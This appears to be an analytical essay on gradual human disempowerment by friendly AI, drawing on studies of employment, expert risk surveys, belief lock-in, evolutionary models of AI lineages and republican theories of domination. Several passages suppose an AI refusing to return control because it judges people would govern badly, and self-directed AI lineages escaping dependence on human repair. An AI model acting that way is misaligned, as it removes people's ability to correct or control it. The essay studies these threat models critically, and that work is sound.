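Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a capability takes less time than reorganising a hospital around it, and people are rightly slow to trust new systems where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will continue to need people, and there will be time to correct mistakes.

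Adoption is fast in some places. The software company that pushed its developers to use AI changed how it reviewed code within a year. People can also keep a job supervising AI without adding much, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands. Such a job pays a wage, but workers have little to bargain with if their approval makes no difference. Slow adoption is still good news because it leaves more time in which strikes and elections work, but it doesn't rule out the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

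Employment figures so far show a narrow effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Irwin and colleagues cite an earlier version of this research as showing a 16 per cent rise in unemployment, but it measured employment. The employment gap can grow without a rise in unemployment if firms hire fewer beginners but dismiss nobody, and the young people find other work.

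A society in which employers hire fewer young programmers still needs most of its workers, so these figures do not show a general loss of leverage. They would be more worrying if the gap spread to older workers or if labour's share of national income began a long decline. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking that share, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. The last two measures could reveal a loss of control even if employment stayed high.

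### What 272 experts expect by 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

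One of the 24 risks in the survey was "loss of human agency and autonomy", defined as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people might feel disempowered, become unable to shape their lives or lose mental abilities. It did not rank among the five most severe risks. Assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts on average gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and only five risks more than 10 per cent. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its average was roughly between 5 and 10 per cent.

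The experts rated power centralisation, in which AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands, as more dangerous by 2030 than people delegating decisions to machines. They gave it an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe without new precautions (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) and 11 per cent with them. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, more than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

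These percentages are a weak guide to the long run. The survey covered five years, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could take decades. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because people might neglect it during the years when they could most easily prevent the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may suit sudden attacks better than gradual social change, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. A $100 billion loss is also a much lower threshold than permanent disempowerment. The figures for different risks cannot simply be added together, because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out.

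The experts' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the replacement of human labour among the causes that safeguards on AI models may be unable to fix. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that aligning each system with its user would not be enough.

### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out how societies push back. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms such as competition between firms, but Jedlička objects that their feedback runs only one way, with each loss of influence leading to further losses. Real societies also have strikes, protest movements, new parties and people who dislike being pushed. He writes that a technology may open a door but people decide whether to go through it, a metaphor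 he borrows from the historian Alex Roland.

How much influence people eventually lose can depend on whether each loss makes further losses larger or smaller, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 2 points a year through automation. If every 10 points already lost cause the loss of 1 more each year, people will have no influence left after 19 years. If every 10 points lost instead provoke enough opposition to win back 1 point a year, the total loss levels off at 20 points.

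Jedlička also thinks that expectations could change events before the technology does. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might strike or elect a government that restricts it, even if the expectation is mistaken. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity". It could protect people's influence, or lead to violent conflict and a government that promises order. Countries might respond differently, and those that restricted AI could fall behind the others.

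He is right that the original argument says too little about opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to protect people through politics and culture, but they expect firms to use their growing wealth to oppose these attempts. Neither side has measured how strong each force would be, and that may change over time. In the calculation, people win back influence at a constant rate, but they may win back less as they lose bargaining power.

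The Industrial Revolution gives some support to both sides. Irwin and colleagues note that in Britain from about 1790 to 1830, output per worker rose quickly while real wages barely changed. Power looms replaced hand-weavers, who had little bargaining power. Workers later won higher pay, safer factories and the vote, partly because the new factories needed them and a strike could stop production. If AI replaces factory and office workers as the looms replaced the weavers, and no new employer needs them, they will no longer be able to stop production by striking.

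## Permanence: when lost control can no longer be regained

If people lose influence to AI, much will depend on whether later generations can regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and the lasting absence of realistic means to restore it. By this definition, people could be numerous, healthy and rich and still be permanently disempowered.

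A loss of influence can last a long time without being permanent. Estonians had almost no say in how their country was run for half a century after the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940, but they regained their independence in 1991. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove permanence. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach.

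### A bad period and an existential catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential risks as those that threaten extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. If humanity lost its influence for a century, that century might be miserable, but everyone born afterwards could still choose a different course, whereas a permanent loss would deny that choice to all later generations.

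Most writing about existential risk from AI describes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She contrasts this with an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken institutions for years until a shock they could once have survived destroys them. In her example, set in 2040, fake news, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened society. Society may partly recover between harms while becoming more fragile overall.

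Criminals and governments cause much of the harm in that example by misusing AI, and a public-serving AI would refuse to help them. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path also ends in an obvious collapse. Disempowerment under friendly AI might happen without one, because shops would still open and elections would still take place.

Loss of control could become permanent without any single event that made recovery impossible. Suppose people who have lost influence have a 10 per cent chance of regaining it each decade. They will almost certainly regain it eventually, and the chance that they still haven't after 500 years is about half of one per cent. If their chance instead halves every decade, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, there is about an 81 per cent chance that they never regain it.

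### What recovery needs

To regain control, people have to notice that they have lost it, want it back, know how to run things themselves, and have enough leverage to make institutions change. A friendly AI system could weaken each of these conditions as a side effect.

A parliament that always passes the budget its AI recommends still holds a vote, but nobody knows whether it could write a workable budget of its own until it tries. It has little reason to try while the recommended budgets are good. Memories of the earlier arrangement also fade. If a country finished handing over control in 2060, someone who was thirty then would be ninety in 2120, and almost nobody younger would remember anything else.

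People who notice that they have lost control may still prefer not to take it back. If taking back control of the economy would cut every household's income by a fifth for ten years, an honest AI adviser would have to tell them. Much of the benefit would go to people not yet born, so an adviser that served only its user might reasonably recommend against the change. Years of advice may also have changed what the user values, so that she no longer sees anything to regain.

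People who have lost skills would have to learn them again. A friendly AI could be an excellent teacher, so skills may be the easiest condition to restore, but relearning them takes time. If an engineer needs fifteen years to learn to run a power grid unaided, a country without such engineers needs the AI's help for fifteen years after deciding to replace it. The country would also need leverage over whoever controls the AI, and people lose leverage as institutions stop needing their work and taxes.

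A friendly AI might not return control when people asked for it. An instruction-following system would do so if the request came from whoever it obeys, but that may be a company that would lose its market or a government that likes the present arrangement. A public-serving system might refuse because it judged, perhaps correctly, that people would govern badly. Friendliness therefore makes recovery much easier when the people who want control back can give the system orders, but it helps much less when they cannot.

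### Recoveries in the past

Several losses in history that must have looked permanent were later reversed. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and it became a state again 123 years later. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years, until parents and teachers brought it back into daily use around 1900. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose a prince as his successor in 1969 and boasted that he had left everything well tied up. After Franco died in 1975, the prince became king and supported reform, and Spain held free elections in 1977.

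Poles could easily see that foreigners ruled them, and they kept their language and their wish for a state. Their opportunity came from outside, when all three empires that had divided Poland collapsed during the First World War. This fits Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios extend present trends and leave out one-off events that can reverse them.

These cases are a biased sample, because people tend to remember the recoveries. Hundreds of languages have died out, and Hebrew is the only one that has gone from having no native speakers to having millions. The old rulers also died, and their successors could decide differently. Franco's plan failed partly because he needed a living king to carry it out. An AI administration would not grow old, and if its designers had fixed its aims, no successor would bring new ones.

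### Beliefs that models and users pass back and forth

To undo a handover of control, people must be able to see that it was a mistake. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that AI could make shared beliefs, including false ones, hard to change. Language models learn from what people write, influence what people believe, and then learn from what people write next.

In their mathematical model, a group of people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own measurements, which contain random errors, and consults an AI that learns from everyone's current beliefs. She treats the AI as an independent source, so when her own opinion comes back through the AI, she counts it as new evidence. She becomes more confident, the AI learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

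Suppose there are N − 1 people and one AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes locked into a false belief, however much evidence arrives, if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which an opinion's weight changes each time it passes through the AI and back to the group. At 0.9, the opinion loses weight on each trip until the evidence eventually outweighs it. At 1.1, its weight grows by a tenth on each trip, so after fifty trips an early error has about 117 times its original weight. With 100 people, both kinds of trust only have to exceed 0.1 for errors to grow this way. Larger groups are not necessarily at greater risk, since an AI that learns from millions of people may give each of them very little weight.

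Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with different opinions, and another copy played an authority that summarised those opinions for them. On all four contested topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and real people also talk to each other and see events for themselves.

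Their evidence about real people comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the users' messages about morality, politics and religion were. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

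Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why variety fell at those dates, and something else may have changed at the same time. People may also raise fewer subjects with a chatbot while their opinions stay as varied as before. A year of data cannot show that any belief has become hard to change, so the drop is weak evidence for lock-in. The mechanism also works only while people overlook the loop, so an adviser could weaken it by telling its user how much of its view came from people like her.

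### Butler's conjecture

If people could not take back control, their welfare would depend on how the systems in charge treated them. In "Darwin among the Machines", an essay published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler supposed that machines would come to rule people but treat them kindly, because machines would need people as people need domestic animals. The essay is partly satire and ends by urging people to destroy every machine immediately.

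The comparison with animals is less comforting than it sounds. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work.

Lo and Zhao (2026) turn Butler's idea into a model of natural selection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They compare lineages, groups of AI systems that share a design, such as a family of models. A lineage grows when more copies of it are running. An aligned lineage spends some of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies. The systems don't have to plan any of this, because whichever design spreads fastest becomes the most common.

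Needing people is not enough for an aligned lineage to outcompete its self-directed rivals. If its services make people richer and better able to maintain machines, those rivals benefit too, without having to provide the services. It needs an advantage its rivals don't share, and Lo and Zhao find one in how people choose which systems to restore after a shared failure. Copies with the same software and infrastructure can all fail together. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If people favour the systems that served them when deciding what to restore, which Lo and Zhao call targeting, then serving people makes a lineage more likely to recover.

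Suppose such a shock happens in one period out of five. These growth figures are invented:

| Lineage | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a shock | Average growth per period | Size after four normal periods and one shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed, relies on people for repair | 3 | 0.1 | 1.52 | 8.1 |
| Aligned | 2.5 | 1 | 2.08 | 39.1 |
| Self-directed, repairs itself | 3 | 1 | 2.41 | 81 |

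Each lineage starts at a size of 1. Growth multiplies from one period to the next, so the right average is the geometric mean. For the lineage in the top row, this is 3^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 1.52. An ordinary average would put that lineage ahead of the aligned one, at 2.42 against 2.2. But the top-row lineage loses nine tenths of its copies in every shock, while the aligned lineage grows more slowly but keeps its copies, and so overtakes it. If the self-directed lineage learns to repair itself, it no longer needs the insurance and outgrows the aligned one.

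A lineage can also mix the two kinds of behaviour. If shocks happened in only one period out of ten, a lineage whose copies served people half the time would grow 2.34-fold per period, faster than a fully aligned lineage (2.28) or a self-directed one that relies on people (2.14). Selection can therefore favour some service to people, but less than they want or need.

### How the protection can end

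The insurance works only if people target their repairs accurately enough and the AI remains dependent enough on those repairs. Suppose shocks happen in 2 per cent of periods and serving people reduces a lineage's normal growth by a tenth. Lo and Zhao's formulas then imply that selection favours no service at all unless people target with more than about 86 per cent accuracy. At that accuracy, they would restore 86 per cent of the copies that had served them and 14 per cent of those that had not. Even with perfect targeting, service disappears once a lineage's own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

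People could avoid both thresholds by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, with enough money or computing power to compensate them for helping. People would still have to work out which systems had earned these rewards.

Self-repair can replace human help suddenly. If a lineage gets more protection from investing in its own repair than from putting the same resources into helping people, selection switches to favoring self-repair. A lineage can also outgrow human help without getting better at repair. If people can restore only a fixed total amount and the number of copies grows tenfold, each copy can expect a tenth as much help, so serving people in return for that help becomes less worthwhile.

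People may also stop targeting. Suppose each household spends 10 a year checking which systems have behaved well, and the resulting good behaviour is worth 100 a year to every household. A household that stops checking saves 10 and loses almost nothing, because one checker makes little difference. But if every household stops, each loses 100 to save 10. In Lo and Zhao's model, such free-riding can end the protection even if AI never learns to repair itself. The model treats careful checking as an inherited trait that dies out, whereas a real government could tax everyone and pay inspectors.

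Human control over which systems may run can establish alignment for a while, but alignment lasts only if something keeps rewarding it. If serving people reduces a lineage's growth by 5 per cent per round of training and deployment, and nobody makes targeted repairs, then after fifty rounds the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value. Lo and Zhao estimate that between 25 and 120 such rounds fit into one human generation.

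They apply the same reasoning to people's ability to manage without AI. They make the drastic assumption that people who rely on AI have no children in a generation when it fails. If staying independent reduces reproduction by 30 per cent and AI has a 6 per cent chance of failing in each generation, selection favours a population in which 20 per cent stay independent. If failures become ten times rarer, the independent share falls to 2 per cent, so more reliable AI would leave fewer people able to take over from it.

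Butler was partly right, because in this model an AI population that depends wholly on human repair cannot drive human numbers to zero. As people become fewer, they can repair less, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. If AI can repair itself, the outcome may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred. Within ten human generations, service to people reached the level needed for lasting human growth in 52 per cent of them. A few extra early shocks could help, because they slowed the AI population while people were still increasing their capacity to restore it.

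### What the model leaves out

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, because nobody has good estimates of how often shared failures will happen or how well people will target repairs. They usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, but in three of their simulated cases this took between 12 and 45 human generations, so people would have had centuries to respond. A lineage whose copies all act alike cannot mix behaviours to spread its risks, and selection favours either full service or none.

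Companies and governments also decide which systems to build, often for reasons that have little to do with how fast a design has spread. If they copied a friendly system exactly and allowed no self-directed rivals, there would be no variation for selection to act on. The model is more relevant to a competitive market with many designs, where a friendly system could lose customers or computing power to one that devotes fewer resources to helping people.

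The model measures people's success by population size, so a large, growing population with no say in anything would count as a good result. Butler's conjecture also leaves out control, because a farmer may treat a horse kindly and still decide where it goes. Even if machines always needed people and treated them well, that would not give people a way to take control back.

### Whether one generation may bind the next

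Suppose everyone alive understood the risks and voted to hand control permanently to a friendly AI, perhaps to end war and disease. At about 130 million births a year, roughly 26 billion people who had no vote would be born into this arrangement over the next two centuries, more than three times the number alive today.

Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that constitutions and laws should expire after that period. Madison replied that later generations benefit from what earlier ones build, so they can fairly inherit some of the debts. He also warned that repeatedly letting every law lapse would cause disorder, and thought that people who leave a law in place can be taken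 to accept it.

That last argument holds only if people have a real opportunity to reject the law. In 1748, David Hume compared people who cannot afford to leave their country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. People born after an irreversible handover to AI would be in the same position, however well the AI governed.

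Every generation limits the next one's choices, for example by building cities in certain places or driving species to extinction. Refusing to use AI would also limit people's choices, since some might die of diseases that it could have cured. Limiting descendants' choices therefore can't be wrong in itself. But descendants can usually rebuild a city or repeal a law, and permanently handing control to AI would take away their power to make such changes.

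An AI that kept following its founders' instructions could enforce them even after every living person had come to disagree. This would remove a check that has worked throughout history, because the dead have been able to bind the living only while some of the living agreed to enforce their wishes. Judges uphold old constitutions because they still accept them, and Spain's new leaders abandoned Franco's system when they no longer wanted it.

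People born after the handover could object to having no say, even if a defender answered that their lives were good and that a different history would have produced different people. Someone can be glad to exist and still want a say, much as the contented subject of a kind king may want a vote. It seems fair for a generation to hand over its own affairs, and even to leave the arrangement running, as long as its children could end it without ruining themselves.

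If people lost control gradually, they might never vote on it. The baker agreed to about a thousand recommendations, nearly all of them sensible, but she never agreed to become unable to run the shop alone. If she has a daughter who inherits the shop and has never seen it run without the adviser, the daughter will depend on an arrangement that neither of them chose.

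## Domination: whether power over people is wrong when it is kindly used

In political philosophy, republicans hold that being in another's power makes a person less free, even if the other never uses that power. Their tradition goes back to ancient Rome and has no connection with modern parties of that name. It gives a reason to object to the adviser's power over the daughter who inherits the bakery, even if she never has reason to complain about how the adviser treats her. Someone who judged the arrangement only by its results would see nothing wrong with it.

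### The kind slave-owner

Suppose an enslaved man in Rome has an easygoing owner who never punishes him and lets him choose his work, friends and hours. Isaiah Berlin defended freedom as non-interference, the view that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices. By that standard, the man seems largely free. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit says that he is not free at all, because he does as he likes only with his owner's permission.

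Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes interference as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by adding a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere in that choice at will. A boss who could fire an employee for her political opinions dominates her, even if he lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit considers domination a serious complaint only in choices that people need in order to live well in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough protection in these choices if they can look each other in the eye without a good reason for fear or deference.

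Interference is not always domination. A gambler who asks casinos to bar him for a year cannot get in, but the casinos are following his own instruction. Likewise, citizens who control their government can pay taxes without being dominated by it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of the rival view, think it can explain most of what is wrong with the Roman's position. If he keeps his free afternoons only by flattering his owner, he already cannot choose both to speak his mind and to go into town. He may also lose much more later. Thomas Jefferson thought of himself as a considerate owner, but he died deeply in debt in 1826, and his heirs soon advertised for sale 130 of the people he had enslaved.

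The theories disagree most clearly about an owner who would certainly never interfere, whatever the man did. If only interference matters, the man has lost almost nothing. Pettit thinks he still has a complaint about the owner's power, which does not shrink as its use becomes less likely. No human owner was that reliable, but a perfectly friendly superintelligence might be. Oberman's guaranteed value, which counts only what a person can secure whatever the adviser does, is a formal counterpart of Pettit's view.

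### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to friendly AI in the journal *AI & Society* in 2023. His argument has five steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must not live under anyone who can interfere in their choices without their control.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in this way, because people would be unable to stop it.
4. Friendliness would make it unwilling to act against their interests, but not unable.
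5. Even a friendly superintelligence would therefore be people's master, so they should not want one to exist.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares AI development to a flight to show why the conclusion would matter. Passengers board because they hope to arrive safely and know that crashes are rare. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home however unlikely a crash was.

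Sparrow takes the third step from researchers who worry about AI safety. Many of them want a superintelligence to be friendly because they expect it to get round any restriction people place on it. Someone who thinks people could keep it under control can reject this step. The argument does not yet apply to the baker, because she can cancel her subscription, although cancelling may ruin her.

Sparrow argues that a government must do more than listen to its citizens. They must also be able to check its power, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly superintelligence that could ignore people would not meet this requirement, even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it.

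The move from "master" to "should not want" is the weakest part of the argument. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and many people would give up some freedom to a machine that could prevent half of those deaths. Sparrow himself allows that people might, in some circumstances, be right to accept such a bargain. He has identified a serious drawback of friendly superintelligence but has not shown that it outweighs every benefit.

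### Whether people should want God to exist

Luck tests Sparrow's argument on God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition, in which God can do anything, knows everything and acts only on good reasons, and is therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could resist. His goodness would not remove that ability, just as friendliness would not remove the AI's. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that he does. Luck argues that they must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

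Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free. Suppose humanity becomes rich and decadent with an AI's help, grows afraid of possible rivals, and tries to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. An AI that could never act against people's interests would let them, and Luck thinks an AI that could stop them would be better. He therefore prefers "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as people can have while someone can still step in when that is right. Parents already have this kind of power over their children. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need, so parents should dominate them as little as possible.

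Luck needs the galaxy example to support a power over everything people do, but it supports only a power to prevent atrocities. Republicans already accept that police may stop a murderer, since murder is an extreme form of interference, but they want someone to be able to hold the police to account. But a machine strong enough to stop a whole civilisation may be hard to limit to preventing atrocities.

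God and an AI also differ in ways that favour Sparrow. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and find out whether they had succeeded. Nobody has to decide whether to create God, either. A person could be glad that a perfectly good, all-powerful being existed and still think it reckless to try to build one. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. He claims only that the loss of freedom would not by itself make the AI's existence bad.

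### Power that has to serve people's interests

Suppose engineers could build a superintelligence that could not even want anything against people's interests. Whether it would dominate them depends on what makes power arbitrary. Pettit used to say that power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects. He now speaks instead of power that those people do not control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains. If the machine moved a town off a flood plain over the residents' objections, and the flood came, it would have served their interests without being under their control. Its power might be arbitrary even by the older definition, because Pettit meant interests that people themselves would avow.

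Pettit does not think that people become free when the powerful restrain themselves. He makes an exception for an agent who is psychologically unable to interfere, as someone with a deep neurosis might be, because that agent lacks the power to do so. A machine with fixed motives might fall under this exception. Sparrow doubts that engineers could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and questions whether a machine unable to form certain desires would be an agent at all. Luck answers the second point well by noting that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

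Permanently fixing a machine's motives would be dangerous if its designers had misunderstood people's interests even slightly, because nobody could correct the mistake. If the designers kept a way to correct it, whoever had the password could change the machine's motives. Pettit distinguishes between what an existing agent can do and the possibility that some agent might gain power one day. By this distinction, an engineer who has the password already dominates everyone the machine could affect. A thief who might steal it next year is only a risk, and people should worry about him in proportion to how likely he is to succeed.

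Frank Lovett, another republican, once argued that power stops being arbitrary when public rules reliably constrain it, even if the rules are undemocratic. A machine that always followed a published code would easily meet this standard. But Lovett accepted that a system like apartheid might also stop counting as domination if officials strictly followed its rules, although it would still be oppressive. Predictable rules are valuable because they let people plan their lives, but people could be subject to them without having any say in them.

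### Whether the machine or the company is the master

Republicans usually agree that only agents can dominate. The weather does not dominate people, however much harm it does, because it has no will. Pettit's standard for agency is modest enough that machines might meet it, though someone might object that they have no will either. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. A dot that notices a price drop and arranges a refund may already do this on a small scale. Pettit adds that a dominating agent must know it has the power to interfere, as a superintelligence presumably would, but his account does not require the agent to be conscious.

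Niko Kolodny, one of Pettit's critics, thinks that people object above all to being ranked beneath someone else. In his account, only individual humans can be superiors or inferiors in this sense, so a machine could not subordinate anyone. He accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but considers inferiority the clearer wrong. His view may not make rule by machines less troubling, since a person with no say in how she lives might take little comfort in knowing that no human ranks above her.

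Even if the machine is only a tool, somebody may dominate people through it. In some warehouses, software assigns the work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind, and they cannot contest its decisions. They could blame the firm that installed it, or an economy in which they cannot afford to refuse such jobs. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican freedom, because they influence people who have little power over them. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, extends the complaint to AI systems that seem more innocent, reasoning that people increasingly depend on them for basic liberties.

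The baker's most likely master today is the company that runs her adviser. It can raise the price, change what the adviser recommends or close her account. A law against sudden price rises would help, and so would a right to move her records to a competitor. These are ordinary republican remedies, because they limit what the company can do to her instead of relying on its good intentions.

A well-meaning adviser might make such remedies less likely. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) warns that personalised advisers could stabilise domination by presenting an injustice as a personal challenge. If the baker's landlord can evict her whenever he likes, her adviser may coach her to stay on good terms with him, even though she and his other tenants need a change in the law. The paper argues that the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers follow, and that some civic burdens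 should not be personalised.

Reforming institutions may not be enough if the machine is much more capable than its overseers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that reform "loses its target" when the difference in ability is itself the source of domination. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do, because they can monitor and contest its decisions. They would gain little from a formal right to overrule a superintelligence if they could not use it. But few legislators understand monetary policy as well as the bank's staff do, and they can still oversee the bank because they can see the rate of inflation and consult economists who disagree with it. A difference in ability therefore need not end control, as long as someone independent can explain what the more capable party is doing.

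A superintelligence that refused to rig an election for its owners would protect the public from those owners, but the public would then depend on the machine's judgment, as it would with a security system that refuses brutal orders. The obvious solution is for the public to control the machine through a legislature and courts.

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that people would not be free even then, because a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any one of its members. Pettit replies that a crowd that could unite against someone is not yet an agent with power over her. Friendly AI could weaken this reply, because the crowd could unite much more easily if everyone had an instruction-following assistant. If Simpson is even partly right, nobody has ever been completely free of domination, so the useful comparison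 is between degrees of domination.

### Pets, children, patients, citizens and clients

The relationship between master and slave is only one model for life with a superintelligence. The alternatives differ in whether the weaker party can leave, whether it can correct the stronger one, and whether it eventually grows up.

| Relation | Can the weaker party leave? | Can it correct the stronger party? | Does it grow up? |
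|---|---|---|---|
| Pet and owner | Seldom safely | Hardly at all | Never to independence |
| Child and parent | Not until nearly adult | A little, and courts or relatives can step in | Yes |
| Patient and doctor | Usually | Yes, by refusing treatment or seeking a second opinion | Usually an adult already, who may recover |
| Citizen and state | Often only at great cost | Yes, together with others | Usually an adult already |
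| Client and lawyer or other agent | Usually | Yes, by giving instructions or dismissing the agent | Usually an adult already |

Marvin Minsky warned in *Life* magazine in 1970 that people might never get control back from computers and would be lucky to end up as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the idea in 2015, saying that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Many pets live longer and more safely than their wild relatives, but their owners decide whether they may breed and when to put them down. Breeders have also reshaped dogs to suit human taste, and some pugs struggle to breathe as a result.

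Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that so far people are domesticating AI, rather than the reverse, because developers, customers and regulators decide which AI systems survive and mostly favour friendly, cooperative ones. That is a fair description of the present, but it would stop being true if AI systems came to choose the designs of their successors. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, though people still decide which models to release.

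Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, prefers the model of a mother and her baby. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts into a machine. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said she thought he had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

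A baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what help to give. A toddler who cries for the scissors will not get them. Hinton's comparison therefore describes care much better than it describes control. Such care may still be the best protection available if a superintelligence is coming and people cannot control it.

Most mothers also want their children to leave home one day. A maternal AI that followed their example would try to make people need it less, but people might never catch up with a machine that kept improving. Adults could also object that they have already grown up. Swan (2026) similarly argues in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* that the parental model is wrong for God's relation to mature rational creatures.

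Patients keep more control than children. They would have less if every doctor relied on the same superintelligence, because a second opinion would add little. Tom O'Shea, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that sick people may be at the mercy of someone who can simply fail to help them. A superintelligence that made all the world's medicines would have this power even if its design prevented it from interfering with anyone.

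Citizens often cannot easily leave their country, so they depend more on votes, courts and protest. These work partly because ministers and judges are people of ordinary ability who live under the same laws. A superintelligence would not need a hospital or a pension, so it would lack an ordinary politician's selfish reasons to fund them properly.

The client-agent relationship gives the weaker party the most control, and it is the closest to how companies sell their AI assistants. But the client can lose that control in practice while the contract stays the same. Suppose a lawyer has run an heiress's estate for forty years and she has never read the accounts. She may still have the right to dismiss him, but in practice her position is closer to that of a child who depends on a parent. Unlike a child, she is becoming less able to manage on her own.

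### Whether life under superior minds could be good

Some people would accept a master if life were good enough. The usual example is the Culture, a spacefaring society in novels that Iain M. Banks published from 1987. Machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where most of its people live. The Minds are vastly more intelligent than people and generally treat them well. Nobody has to work, and most people live in good health for about four centuries. They are free to leave, and part of the population does break away when the Culture goes to war. They are much better off than pets, but those who stay could not stop the Minds if the Minds turned against them.

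Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the term "friendly AI", criticised the Culture in his 2008 essay "Amputation of Destiny". He was less concerned with people's freedom than with what they had left to do. They play complicated games, but little they do has lasting consequences. They don't become more intelligent as they age, although he thought they ought to grow into Minds themselves. Worst of all, in his view, they are minor characters in the history of their own civilisation. He compared them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, whose efforts seem to matter little once the lion Aslan arrives and defeats the enemy. Yudkowsky preferred a powerful AI that was not a person, so that it could work in the background and leave the main parts to people.

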